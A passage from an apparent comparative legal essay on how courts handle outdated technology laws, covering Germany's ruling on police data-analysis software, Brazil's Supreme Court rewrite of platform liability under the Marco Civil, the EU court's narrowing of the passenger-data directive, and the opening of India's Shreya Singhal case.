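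In its Kalkar decision of 1978, the Court upheld the Act. Parliament itself had to make the basic decision for or against nuclear power, and it had done so. It did not have to write out the safety rules. The Act required precautions in line with the current state of science and technology, and the Court thought this open wording protected people better than fixed standards, which would hold back technical progress and safety. The Court added that if developments nobody could foresee at the time cast serious doubt on the basis of a law, the constitution may oblige the legislature to examine whether to keep its original decision. German lawyers call this a duty to monitor and correct.

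The Court applied the idea to surveillance in 2005, when it upheld the use of a GPS tracker on a suspect's car under a statute that referred only to technical means of observation. It held that a legislature did not have to exclude every future invention from such a statute, but had to watch technical developments and make new rules if necessary.

The duty makes the legislature, which has the best claim to update a law, responsible for doing so. But the duty is weak, because the legislature largely decides for itself when a development is serious enough to require an update, and a court can enforce the duty only if someone brings a suitable case. In 2023 the Court asked for more, because it wanted the limits in the statute from the start.

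The difference makes sense because the open wording of the Atomic Energy Act made reactor operators' obligations stricter as science improved, whereas that of the police laws widened the state's powers over citizens as software improved. The GPS statute also widened the state's powers, but a tracker follows one suspect, while hessenDATA could draw in anyone with an entry in the police files.

### Which details officials may settle

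If every limit had been put in a statute, the statute would itself have become outdated, and legislatures would have had to revise its technical rules again and again. The Court recognised that rules on data and methods "require frequent updating", so a legislature may leave the details to delegated rulemaking or to published administrative rules.

The statute must still settle the main points. It has to specify which datasets may go into the platform, or at least ensure that published criteria do so. If the police are analysing data before any identifiable danger exists, the statute must keep out data from bugged homes and hacked computers, exclude self-learning systems and set basic limits on automation. A legislature that wants officers to begin with specific search terms must say so in the law. Officials may then decide matters such as how to enforce access rights, label sensitive data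 and design the analysis in detail.

Officials must set out whatever they decide in general terms, document it and publish it. People rarely learn that the police have analysed their data, so they do not sue, and administrative courts cannot refine vague rules case by case. Publication lets data protection officers check the rules instead. The Hessian police's own limits failed this requirement because they were not in any public document. Both states' laws already required labelling, with some exceptions, but it was not taking place at all.

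This part of the judgment does more to keep the law adaptable than the ruling on the two laws, because officials can adjust the details within the statute's outer limits as software changes, without waiting for parliament or another lawsuit.

### Void in Hamburg, conditional in Hesse

In Germany, an unconstitutional provision is normally void. But if its sudden loss would endanger exceptionally important public interests, the Court may declare it merely "incompatible" with the Basic Law and order that it stay in force for a time.

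The Court saw no reason to delay voiding Hamburg's law, since nothing suggested that the police there planned to use the power soon. Police in Hesse used it thousands of times a year, but had not used its more far-reaching possibilities. Police practice therefore determined what happened to each law, although the Court had given it no weight when judging whether the laws were valid.

Until 30 September 2023 at the latest, the Hessian police could analyse data to prevent crimes only under these conditions:

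- Specific facts had to support a suspicion that someone had already committed a particularly serious offence, from a shorter list than the one in the statute.
- The circumstances of that case had to suggest that similar offences would follow and would endanger life and limb or the security of the state.
- An officer had to confirm both points in writing each time, and explain why the data in question was suitable for preventing the expected offence.
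- The police had to leave out information from bugged homes, hacked computers, phone surveillance, phone traffic records, long-term observation, undercover officers, informants and similarly intrusive sources.

The Court took the first two conditions from the Hessian police's practice and tightened them. It had said this practice could be a starting point for a valid law if the legislature also narrowed the data and the methods. The Court's conditions narrowed the data but did not limit the methods, presumably because the police were not yet using the most intrusive ones.

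The Court combined suspended invalidity with an interim judicial rule. Its conditions protected everyone in the police files from the first day, whereas in the Canadian registry case the old law continued unchanged for everyone except the man who had sued. The conditions also had a fixed end, unlike the interim rule that Brazil's Supreme Court wrote for internet platforms in 2025, which applies until the legislature replaces it. The German Court stated that its conditions "do not predetermine" the new law, so Hesse remained free to choose different limits within the constitution.

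Although the judges wrote rules, their intervention is easier to defend because they borrowed much of the content from the police and let the rules expire after seven and a half months. The deadline also rightly put pressure on the legislature, because the state would lose a power its government wanted if the legislature did nothing.

### A wave of new laws

Hesse amended section 25a in 2023. The judgment also had an effect far beyond the two states. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of federal and state legislation on data analysis. It also counts nearly three dozen earlier decisions on the security authorities' data powers in which the Court likewise demanded improvements without rejecting the tool itself. Legislatures seem to have treated the judgment as a guide to creating such powers as much as a warning against them.

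*Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Singelnstein, 2024) challenged Hesse's new version of the law on 21 June 2024. Singelnstein had already represented complainants against the first version. In December 2024, the state removed restrictions on the use of AI in hessenDATA. Its stated aim was to extend what the platform could do, according to *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), which a German hackers' association submitted to the Court in the new case.

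North Rhine-Westphalia also used Palantir's Gotham software. GFF filed a complaint against that state's law in October 2022, before the Court ruled on Hesse and Hamburg (GFF, 2022). The state amended the law extensively in late 2025, and in February 2026 the Court declined to hear the complaint, without ruling on the merits of either version. The state's police may still use Gotham.

GFF reports that the Bavarian police used their version of the software for at least a year before the state created a legal basis for it. GFF (2025) challenged the new provision in July 2025. In its complaint, it questions whether the provision is clear enough, partly because it refers to rules made by other legislatures, and whether the Bavarian parliament decided enough of the essentials itself.

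The federal government followed in spring 2026 with bills to give the same kind of power to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. On 20 October, *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026), a news item from the Bundestag, the federal parliament, still described these powers as planned. By mid-November, parliament had already passed a reform of the intelligence services that includes new AI powers for them, according to Buchheim and Harnisch's *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?* (2026). They argue that the legislature used a sense of urgency as a "magic formula" to escape established requirements, and that it failed to place the domestic intelligence service under the stricter control it needed.

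### Did the new laws adopt the Court's limits?

Critics say that legislatures have copied the form of the judgment but not its limits. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, point out that the Court explained at length how a statute can make data analysis less intrusive, above all through the choice of data, and find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of this. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects that the police merge the records of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before anyone runs an analysis. Botta considers the laws unconstitutional for this storage alone, because they set neither time limits for it nor conditions for entering someone's data.

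Hesse's amended law is good evidence for the critics. According to Kurz and colleagues, the section now lists the kinds of data the police may use, as the Court had asked, but the list covers most of the data they hold. It includes phone surveillance and traffic data, which the Court's interim conditions had excluded. The only data the law excludes because of how the police obtained it is data from bugged homes and hacked computers. The law also turns the Court's sliding scale into a general principle, that weightier reasons allow more complex analysis, but does not specify which methods belong at which level. Journalists found that the police use hessenDATA about 15,000 times a year, slightly more than before the judgment, and that the same data still goes into the system, with some results now hidden from officers.

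Still, a long list of data is not unconstitutional in itself. The Court left the choice of datasets to the legislature but said that a larger pool of data requires a stricter threshold. The Hessian case will therefore probably depend on whether the new thresholds are strict enough for such broad data and for AI.

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026) would allow data analysis to prevent a crime only if facts suggest that a person will commit a certain kind of serious offence within a foreseeable time. The offence must threaten life, liberty, the state or important property. This threshold is close to the Court's definition of an identifiable danger, so the federal bill is harder to criticise on this point. It is much looser on data and methods. The Federal Criminal Police Office could merge any data it may access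 for its tasks, subject to the existing rules on purpose limitation, and the list of permitted functions resembles the one in Hesse's original law. The Court's 2023 judgment expressly left open whether a statute with the strict threshold must also limit data and methods.

The government defends the bill as a response to terrorism, attacks on infrastructure and growing volumes of data. It stresses that the police would analyse only data they have lawfully obtained, and that speed matters during an attack. BDK (2026), the German detectives' association, agrees, because much crime is now organised digitally and across borders. The bill would also forbid discriminatory algorithms and any seriously harmful decision made by a machine alone. Rohrbach's *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (2026) nevertheless finds that the federal drafts leave questions of discrimination, human control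 and legal protection unanswered. The bill's wording partly supports this criticism, since it requires the police to ensure that no discriminatory algorithms emerge but does not say how they should check. GFF's *Stellungnahme der Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte e.V. im Rahmen der Verbändebeteiligung* (2026) had called the ministry's earlier drafts largely unconstitutional.

The government also presents its bill as "neutral as to technology and product". Parliament would then not have to amend the law for each new system, but the duty to monitor and correct becomes more important. That duty is hard to carry out if the supplier keeps changing the software. Kurz and colleagues note that Hesse's law lets the head of the police authority order major changes to the platform after hearing the data protection commissioner. In 2023 a research institute inspected Bavaria's version for €430,000, but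 it could assess the software only as it was then, and the version now in use is probably quite different.

Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, adds that police analysis tools will usually count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and that many of the constitutional limits remain unsettled. The Court could settle some of them when it rules on the complaints against Hesse and Bavaria. It does not appear to have decided either by early December 2026, more than two years after the second Hessian complaint.

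## Brazil's internet liability rule: a court writes the interim replacement

On 26 June 2025, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF) found a central article of the country's main internet law partly unconstitutional and wrote a replacement that applies until Congress passes a new law. The replacement covers almost every online service that carries its users' content and, unlike the German court's conditions for Hesse, has no fixed end date. Unlike the American and German cases, this one concerned a provision that was itself outdated, and the Court held it invalid for that reason.

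### The court-order rule of 2014

Congress passed the Marco Civil da Internet, a law on rights and duties online, in 2014 after wide public consultation. Under Article 19, a platform had to compensate someone harmed by a user's post only if it had failed to comply with a court order to remove that post. Platforms could still delete posts when people complained, but they owed nothing for ignoring a complaint. The article's stated purpose is to ensure freedom of expression and prevent censorship. A company that may have to pay for any post it leaves up has an incentive to delete lawful posts too.

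Article 21 made an exception for nude or sexual images published without consent. A platform was liable if it left them up after the victim notified it directly. Copyright also fell outside Article 19, according to *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in Stanford's WILMap database.

Cortez and Pilati, in *O entendimento do STF sobre os Temas 533 e 987*, consider Article 19 a reasonable choice for its time. The main foreign model was the broad immunity of Section 230 in the United States, and Brazil took a middle course. Brazilians had also seen how clumsy a court's intervention could be. In 2007 a court blocked YouTube across the country because of the difficulty of removing one video of a television presenter, as Artigo 19's *Judgment on the Constitutionality of Article 19* recounts. (Artigo 19 is a free-expression organisation, named after a different Article 19, in the Universal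 Declaration of Human Rights.)

In 2017 the STF received two appeals about platforms that had waited for a court order before removing content. In one, someone had set up a Facebook profile in the name of a person who had no account and used it to insult others. Facebook did not act on a report made through its complaints tool and deleted the profile only when a court ordered it to. In the other, members of a group on Orkut, Google's former social network, had called a teacher "ugly" and "unbearable". She asked Orkut to delete the group, but it refused until a court ordered it to. Lower courts awarded damages against both companies. Both replied that they had obeyed the removal orders, according to the STF's summary of the case, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*.

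### How a valid rule became unconstitutional

The STF held, by eight votes to three, that Article 19 is "partially and progressively" unconstitutional. "Partially" means that the court-order rule still applies to some content and some services. "Progressively" means that a rule that was valid when the legislature made it can become invalid as the facts change.

Cortez and Pilati write that the 2014 law assumed a judge could act in time to limit the harm, but a post can now spread so fast that the harm is done before a judge sees it. The law also treated platforms as neutral carriers, while today their algorithms decide which posts people see, and they sell extra reach to anyone who pays. Justice Luís Roberto Barroso relied on this point in his vote. Cortez and Pilati also describe organised campaigns that the 2014 Congress had not expected, including the online mobilisation before the attacks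 of 8 January 2023 on Brazil's democratic institutions.

As in *Duguid*, changed facts alone would not have been enough. The STF could go further because of a doctrine that Brazil took from German constitutional law. Barata (2025) explains in *Brazil Supreme Court Ruling Redefines Framework for Platform Liability* that, under this doctrine, fundamental rights oblige the state to protect people from one another as well as to leave them alone. A law that protects people too little can therefore be unconstitutional. The Court called this a "state of partial omission" and used that finding to extend a law that covered too little, which courts can seldom do. The German duty to monitor and correct rests on a similar idea but leaves the correction to the legislature.

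The doctrine's weakness is that nobody can say when the facts have changed enough. Barata finds the Court's account of the facts oversimplified, especially its view that platforms moderate content only to please advertisers and will do it properly only if they are liable. The argument about slow courts does not depend on that view. But Congress presumably knew in 2014 that courts were slow, since Article 21 spared victims of non-consensual intimate images the wait. The decision therefore seems to rest partly on new facts and partly on a new judgment about how much harm Brazil should tolerate for the sake of free speech.

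A rule that becomes invalid gradually also leaves no obvious start date for its replacement. At first the STF decided only that its ruling would apply to the future. In 2026 it set the start date at 5 August 2025, the day it published the minutes of the judgment, and included older content still online after that date. This avoided most of the dispute about past conduct that followed *Barr*. The two cases before the Court fit the scheme less well. Google won because the Orkut events happened before the Marco Civil, as Cortez and Pilati explain. Facebook lost, although its case began in 2014 and it had obeyed the court order.

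### The replacement, tier by tier

The STF presented its new rule as an interpretation of Article 19 that would apply "until new legislation" arrived. But Article 19 is about court orders, and no ordinary reading of it could produce the new rule. Artigo 19 points out that the Court created kinds of liability that the statute did not contain, so this was an interim judicial rule rather than a reading down of the statute. Because the appeals raised a question of general importance, the rule binds every other court in Brazil.

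The table summarises the final version of June 2026, as drafted by Justice Toffoli, in *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*.

| What is involved | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Most crimes and unlawful acts, and accounts reported as fake | It leaves the content up after a notice, unless it reviewed the content diligently and can show reasonable doubt that it was unlawful |
| Unlawful content in paid advertisements or boosted posts, or spread by artificial means | No notice is necessary, but the platform escapes if it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
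| Serious crimes on a closed list | No notice is necessary, but the platform must have failed systemically to prevent or remove such content |
| Offences against honour, such as defamation | It disobeys a court order |
| E-mail and private messages, closed video or voice meetings, and services that do not influence what circulates | It disobeys a court order |

Notice and takedown, once the exception for intimate images, is now the general rule. A platform that receives a notice has to judge for itself whether the post is unlawful. If it leaves the post up and a court later rules it unlawful, the platform and the author are jointly liable, so the victim can claim the full amount from either.

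For advertisements, liability depends on how the content spread. The STF reasoned that because a platform approves the advertisements it sells, it can be presumed to know what they contain.

The list of serious crimes covers attacks on the democratic order, terrorism, incitement to suicide or self-harm, incitement to discrimination, crimes against women because of their sex, sexual crimes against children and other vulnerable people, and human trafficking. Platforms must remove this content immediately and try to prevent it from appearing. A platform fails systemically if its measures do not give the highest level of safety that the state of the art allows for that kind of service. A single missed post is not a systemic failure, although the notice rule still applies to it.

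Like the standard in Germany's Atomic Energy Act, this one becomes stricter as technology improves. It is probably the most durable part of the rule. It is also hard for platforms to follow because, as Artigo 19 notes, the Court gave them no objective criteria for prevention.

The STF kept the court-order rule for offences against honour so that platforms would not delete criticism whenever its target objected. But once a court has found a post unlawful, every social network must remove identical copies after a simple notice. The Court also kept the rule for private messages, whose secrecy the constitution protects. Cortez and Pilati identify WhatsApp as the main channel for disinformation in Brazil, so this exception leaves part of the problem unaddressed. Artigo 19 thinks very large groups and open channels may not count as private communication, in which case the notice rule would apply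 to them.

Online marketplaces follow consumer law instead. The Court also ordered platforms to set up systems for notices and due process, publish annual transparency reports and keep a legal representative in Brazil.

### One AI-generated video under the new rule

A fraudster uses AI to make a video in which a well-known doctor recommends a worthless cure for diabetes, then pays a social network to show it to older users. Under the original Article 19, the network would have been liable to a patient who bought the cure only if it had ignored a court order to remove the video.

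Now the patient can claim compensation even if nobody reported the video. The court presumes the network was at fault unless the network proves otherwise, perhaps with records of how it checks advertisers and how quickly it removed this advertisement.

Some viewers then repost the video without paying to promote it. The presumption does not cover these copies, so somebody must notify the network. The network can then keep a copy online without risking damages only if a diligent review leaves reasonable doubt that the video is unlawful, which is unlikely with an obvious fraud. If the fraudster uses hundreds of automated accounts to spread the video, the presumption applies again. If a user sends the video to a relative in a private message, the messaging company is liable only after disobeying a court order.

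The doctor may object to the damage to their reputation, an offence against honour. Such offences normally require a court order, but paid advertisements like this video require no notice. The Court's text doesn't settle which rule prevails. Artigo 19 takes the presumption to cover any unlawful content in advertisements, which would favour the doctor.

A video of a general calling for a coup might count as one of the listed serious crimes. If so, the network could also be liable for a systemic failure, but the claimant would need evidence beyond this one video.

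None of these results depends on whether the video was made with AI. The final rule is technology-neutral, but the first version was less clear on this point.

### Thirteen motions and a second version

The 2025 text applied the presumption to content spread by an "artificial distribution network (chatbot or robots)". Artigo 19 found three possible meanings for this phrase, which most plausibly referred to automated accounts but could also have covered anything written by a system such as ChatGPT, or even the platforms' own recommendation algorithms. In repairing an outdated law, the Court had used a technological term whose meaning was also changing.

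The STF received thirteen motions for clarification, which ask a court to resolve unclear points in a judgment, and decided them on 17 June 2026, according to a Baker McKenzie legal update. The court replaced the phrase about chatbots with "artificial mechanisms for the inorganic dissemination of unlawful content", to avoid implying that automation was unlawful in itself. It also changed the "presumption of liability" to a rebuttable presumption of fault. This second change mainly clarified the wording, because the 2025 text had already let platforms avoid liability by proving diligence and had ruled out liability without fault, though its wording suggested otherwise.

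The new defence of reasonable doubt matters more, because the 2025 text gave platforms no guidance on debatable notices, so deletion was the safe choice. The Court also made platforms jointly liable with the author, which makes wrongly keeping a post more expensive. For the serious crimes, it allowed both platforms and authors to ask a judge to block a removal before it happens.

The STF also did not specify what a valid notice must contain or how quickly a platform must act. Justices André Mendonça, Nunes Marques and Luiz Fux wanted the duty of care to apply only to clearly unlawful content, but the majority disagreed.

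The STF corrected its own rule within a year, which is quick for this field, especially since it had taken eight years to decide the appeals. It could do so because the case was still open. It declared its decision final on the day it made the correction, so fixing any further mistake will require a new case, a government regulation or a statute.

### The president's decrees

On 20 May 2026, with the motions still pending, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed two decrees under the Marco Civil. Decree 12,975, published in the official gazette, Diário Oficial da União (2026), fills several of the gaps. A notice is void unless it identifies the content, the suspected offence and the person complaining. Platforms must consider context, including satire and parody, before they remove a post. The decree also gives supervision to the data protection agency, the ANPD, which can set deadlines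 for removal and lighter duties for small services but may not ask a platform to take down individual posts.

Decree 12,976 concerns violence against women online. Platforms have two hours after a notice to remove nude images published without consent, six hours for clearly illegal content such as threats or stalking, and 24 hours in other cases, according to Ramalho (2026), in *Moraes analisará decreto de Lula contestado por risco de censura*. The law firm BMA reports that the decree also restricts the use of AI in intimate content.

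Decree 12,975 "presumes the liability" of platforms for paid content, a phrase that the STF abandoned four weeks after the decree was issued. CGI.br's *Nota Pública sobre os Decretos nos. 12.975/2026 e 12.976/2026* (2026), a statement by Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, had supported the decrees but warned that the pending motions might require changes to them. The old phrase may do little harm in practice, because the decree gives platforms the same defence as the STF does.

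The decrees took effect in July. By then opponents had brought at least two lawsuits, one of them in the STF itself. They argue that the Court had left it to Congress to define platforms' duties, choose a supervisor and set the procedure for penalties, and that the government acted before the Court had finished. *Governo regulou big techs no escuro, diz ação* (Machado da Costa, 2026) reports that one claimant, the association ABLE, also argues that the government did no impact analysis and may drive out small platforms, which would benefit the largest ones.

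In its final ruling, the STF repeated its appeal to Congress but added that the executive could regulate the matter and organise supervision in the meantime. Baker McKenzie suggests that this addition may acknowledge the two decrees. It helped the government by weakening the claim that only Congress could act, but it does not show that every duty in the decrees follows from the ruling. For example, the six-hour deadline also covers slander and insults against women, while the Court generally left offences against honour to judges.

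The arrangement is an unusual form of delegated rulemaking because the decrees fill in the details of a statute that a court rewrote. Congress never voted on the general notice rule or the duty of care that the ANPD now supervises.

### The dissents, the critics and the defence

Mendonça, Nunes Marques and Edson Fachin dissented in 2025. They would have kept Article 19 as Congress wrote it and required a court order in every case, including the most serious.

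Defenders of the ruling point to Congress's failure to act. Cortez and Pilati stress that Congress had eleven years to update the law. Its main attempt, Bill 2,630 of 2020, passed the Senate and then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. Artigo 19 describes intense lobbying by technology companies and verbal attacks by Elon Musk, the owner of X, on Justice Alexandre de Moraes. The Chamber withdrew the bill from its agenda, and a working group meant to revive it produced nothing. In the defenders' view, the STF supplied the minimum protection the constitution requires and left the final decision to Congress.

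Congress's inaction is the weaker part of this defence, because Congress chose Article 19 deliberately and it remained Congress's choice when later bills failed. The duty to protect gives better support, but it justifies finding the old rule insufficient more readily than it justifies this particular replacement. The last version of Bill 2,630 would have made platforms liable for promoted content without notice, much as the Court later did. But the bill's duty of care would have applied only during set periods of imminent risk, while the Court's applies all the time. The Court also made notice and takedown the general rule, which was not one of the bill's two grounds of liability. The interim rule is therefore stricter than the bill Congress could not pass, so it is hard to call it a bare minimum.

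Barata's main objection is that liability gives private companies, many of them foreign, the power to decide what Brazilians may lawfully say. He considers this most dangerous for political speech, because the laws on glorifying a coup are broad and disputed. He also faults the Court for neglecting the need for an independent regulator and for rules on fair and transparent moderation. Some of these criticisms fit the adopted rule poorly, because Barata describes Justice Fux's vote. Fux would have made platforms liable for attacks on a person's honour after a notice, and would have presumed "without exception" that they knew of unlawful paid content. The adopted rule requires a court order for honour offences, lets platforms rebut the presumption and obliges them to provide due process and transparency reports.

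The objection about deletion remains strong, because a platform may have to pay if it leaves an unlawful post up but owes the author nothing if it removes a lawful post under the duty of care and a judge later restores it. Artigo 19 warns that organised groups could exploit the notice rule by flooding platforms with complaints about lawful campaigns, such as those for decriminalising drugs. The defence of reasonable doubt reduces this danger, but it requires the platform to review the post carefully, which costs more than deleting it.

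Artigo 19 also doubts that courts can design such a policy. It observes that the STF seems to have had large social networks in mind but wrote a rule for all "internet application providers", a term that includes non-profit encyclopaedias and scientific archives. The Court partly accepted this point in 2026 when it exempted services that do not influence which content circulates.

### What Congress has done since

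The STF gave Congress no deadline. Deadlock in Congress preserved platforms' protection under Article 19 until the Court's 2025 ruling, but it now keeps the Court's stricter rule in place. Lawmakers who like that rule therefore have little reason to replace it.

Opponents in Congress have focused on the president's decrees. By June 2026 deputies had introduced at least 13 proposals to overturn them, according to Brasil de Fato's *Oposição na Câmara se mobiliza para derrubar decreto de combate à violência* (2026). Senado Federal's *Para Amin, decreto sobre plataformas na internet estimula censura prévia* (2026) reports that on 12 August Senator Esperidião Amin was still asking for a vote on a similar proposal. He argues that Decree 12,975 encourages censorship and intrudes on Congress's exclusive powers. Even if these proposals passed, they would remove only the decrees, and courts would still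 apply the STF's rule.

Lula won re-election in October and promised to regulate the platforms, which he accused of allowing foreign interference in the campaign. On 3 December the Chamber passed a government bill on competition in digital markets, which now goes to the Senate. The bill would create a new division in the competition authority to prepare special obligations for large companies (Câmara dos Deputados, *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*). Experts interviewed for Diário do Nordeste's *O que está em jogo no avanço das regras para big techs* (2026) describe competition as one of two pillars of platform regulation, the other being transparency and responsibility for content. Article 19 concerns the second pillar, where the Court's interim rule still applies more than seventeen months after the judgment.

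## Reading a law down: EU passenger data and India's internet law

Other courts had stretched the interpretation of a law far before Brazil's Supreme Federal Court did. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) upheld a directive on air passenger data but narrowed most of its main provisions. In 2015 India's Supreme Court narrowed the rule on when internet companies must remove content. In the same judgment it struck down a speech offence, but the police kept using it for years.

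Neither law was clearly outdated. The EU directive was six years old when the court ruled, and the Indian provisions dated from a 2008 amendment. Both courts objected to how much the laws allowed, not to their age. But a court can narrow an outdated provision the same way, and these two judgments are old enough for their effects to be visible.

### The passenger data directive

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR). It can include the seat, luggage weight, payment details and special meal requests (Kuşkonmaz, 2023, *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*). The EU adopted the PNR Directive in April 2016, after terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels. The directive requires airlines to send these records to a national passenger information unit for every flight between the EU and a country outside it. Member states may add flights within the EU.

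The unit's software compares each record with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which are patterns meant to pick out people nobody had suspected. A member of staff must check every match before the unit passes it on.

Belgium also applied the system to trains, buses and ferries. The Ligue des droits humains, a human rights association, challenged the Belgian law in 2017, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the CJEU. The CJEU ruled on 21 June 2022. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the directive set up "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance but was valid provided that it was interpreted restrictively. The CJEU relied on the principle that courts must, as far as possible, interpret an EU act in a way that does not affect its validity.

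The main limits were these:

| Subject | The directive as enacted | The directive as the CJEU reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Flights within the EU | States may include all of them or a selection | All of them only during a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat, for a limited time; otherwise only routes, travel patterns or airports that give specific grounds |
| Storage | Five years for every passenger | Six months, and longer only if objective evidence links the passenger to a risk |
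| Crimes | Terrorism, and listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years | The same offences, but only if they are serious in practice and have an objective link to air travel |
| Databases | "Relevant databases", including lists of wanted persons and objects | Only lists of persons and objects sought or under alert |
| Later requests for data | Outside approval only for data older than six months | Approval by a court or independent authority at any age, except in urgent cases |

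The CJEU left the checks on flights into and out of the EU in place for all passengers, because exempting any group would give dangerous people a way around them.

The method is most convincing in the ruling on databases. The directive allowed comparison with "relevant" databases, "including" those on wanted persons. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU found "relevant" too vague, since it could let units run passengers' names through intelligence files and build detailed profiles of people who had only bought a ticket. The court found the reference to wanted persons precise enough, so it read this example as the only kind of database allowed. It also noted that units "may" compare data, which leaves them free to do less than the text permits.

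### What "pre-determined" rules out

The directive does not mention artificial intelligence, but the CJEU derived a limit on it from the word "pre-determined". Someone must set the criteria before the software applies them, so a self-learning system that can change the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review" does not meet this requirement.

The judges also reasoned that automated comparison produces many false matches, so the system depends on staff who can recognise them and passengers who can contest them in court. If nobody can work out why a program selected a passenger, staff cannot check the match and the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy.

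Suppose a unit sets its software to flag passengers on one route who book less than a day ahead, pay in cash and check in no luggage. If the software then learns from past arrests to count seat choice too and to give cash less weight, no official has set the criteria behind the next match. But if an analyst uses machine learning to find patterns in old records, examines the results and writes a fixed rule, the criteria in that rule would arguably still be pre-determined.

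Commentators disagree about how much the passage forbids. Kuşkonmaz calls it a "de facto ban" on machine learning. According to a post on Verfassungsblog (2023), the passage is "rather ambiguous". Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, thinks it probably covered most of the AI software then available, but warns that security agencies could avoid it by choosing systems that explain their results or that involve a human in the learning.

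The narrower view fits the judgment better, because the CJEU described the forbidden systems by their behavior and did not exclude machine learning as such. It remains unclear whether the judgment allows a model that engineers train once and then freeze. Such a model does not change its own criteria, so it passes the first test, but it may be too opaque to pass the second. Germany's Constitutional Court, which cited this judgment in 2023, allowed self-learning systems in police work only with special safeguards.

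### A different directive from the one enacted?

Thönnes argues that the CJEU should have annulled the directive. Almost none of its central provisions survived intact, and some of the new limits have no basis in the text. EU law already recognises that a judge cannot interpret a national statute against its wording, and Thönnes sees no reason to treat the EU's own legislation differently. In 2014 the CJEU had annulled another directive, on phone and internet records, instead of supplying the safeguards it lacked. (Thönnes had earlier worked for GFF on a similar case against the PNR Directive.)

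The criticism is strongest on storage. The directive required states to keep the data for five years and to mask passengers' identities after six months. The CJEU reasoned that this created two periods, and that under the preamble, storage should last only as long as was necessary and proportionate. It concluded that storage during the second period did not meet that standard for most passengers. But the article itself required states to keep ordinary passengers' data for the full five years.

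The criticism is weaker for flights within the EU. The directive let states choose whether to apply it to these flights, and its preamble called for them to respect fundamental rights in doing so. Courts often require governments to use discretionary powers proportionately, even if the statute does not repeat that requirement in each article.

The reply to Thönnes is that annulment would have removed the whole system, including the passenger checks that the CJEU found justified and safeguards such as human review and the ban on criteria based on race, religion or health. National passenger data laws would have remained until someone challenged them one by one. Irion (2022), in *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, describes the judgment as a repair and notes that many states had passed laws on communications data in breach of earlier CJEU rulings. No one could count on a quick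 replacement either, since the European Commission had first proposed EU rules on passenger data in 2007.

This is a good argument against immediate annulment, but the CJEU can also declare an EU act invalid and preserve its effects until the legislature replaces it, which is a form of suspended invalidity. If it had done so here, the European Parliament and the member states would have had to vote on the new limits. Excessive storage would have continued for longer, unless the judges had also set interim conditions, as the German court later did for Hesse.

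### How member states have complied

Several governments first looked for a way to keep collecting data on all flights within the EU. In September 2022, national delegations complained that covering only selected flights had "a number of significant disadvantages", according to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*. A discussion paper from the Council of the EU, where the governments meet, suggested a "filter". Units would still compare the data from every flight with lists of wanted people, but would not apply the criteria to other passengers or store their data. Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reports that in November members of the European Parliament accused governments of trying to get around the judgment, while the Commission replied that the governments wanted to comply.

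Belgium's Constitutional Court ended the case on 12 October 2023. It annulled part of the Belgian law and upheld the rest "provided that it is interpreted in a certain manner", according to the press release on *Judgment 131/2023* (2023). A Belgian official therefore has to read the statute, this judgment and the CJEU's judgment to know the rules.

Nearly three years after the CJEU's ruling, the EU's data protection authorities still saw "a substantial lack of implementation efforts". The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) acknowledged that some states had begun to adapt, but urged every state to change its statutes as well as its practice.

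Germany's published figures show how uneven compliance can be within one country. In 2025 its system automatically deleted about 585.5 million records at the six-month limit and kept fewer than 400,000 in masked form, according to the government's answers in *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). The rule on outside approval also had an effect. In 2024 judges examined and approved all 4,247 admissible requests to search stored data (Deutscher Bundestag, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland*, 2025).

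The limit on flights within the EU has achieved much less. At the end of 2025 Germany was processing passenger data from every incoming route from other member states and 235 outgoing ones. It covered 631,768 such flights during the year, about 17 per cent more than in 2024. This need not be a breach, because the government says it selects flights according to a risk assessment, but selecting every incoming route is hard to distinguish from not selecting at all. The Data Protection Board accepts that a state may end up covering practically all flights if it has assessed them individually, but it had in mind small countries with few airports, unlike Germany.

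The dispute about self-learning systems concerns a small part of this work. Matches with German databases produced 242,427 cases in 2025, and matches with patterns produced 4,615. In October 2025 the unit was using 83 patterns, the oldest since December 2021. The CJEU requires regular reviews of such criteria, but the figures do not show how often officials review them.

German practice has changed faster than German law. In July 2026, an airline association's entry in the lobbying register, *Gesetz zur Änderung von Vorschriften über die Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten* (Lobbyregister, 2024), still listed as a project the bill to adapt Germany's passenger data statute to the judgment.

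### India: one section struck, another narrowed

India's Supreme Court applied two remedies to the Information Technology Act of 2000 in a single judgment, *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, on 24 March 2015. Section 66A, which Parliament added in 2008, made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to send online messages that were "grossly offensive" or that caused annoyance. Shreya Singhal, a law student, challenged it after police arrested two young women over a Facebook post about the shutdown of Mumbai following a politician's death.

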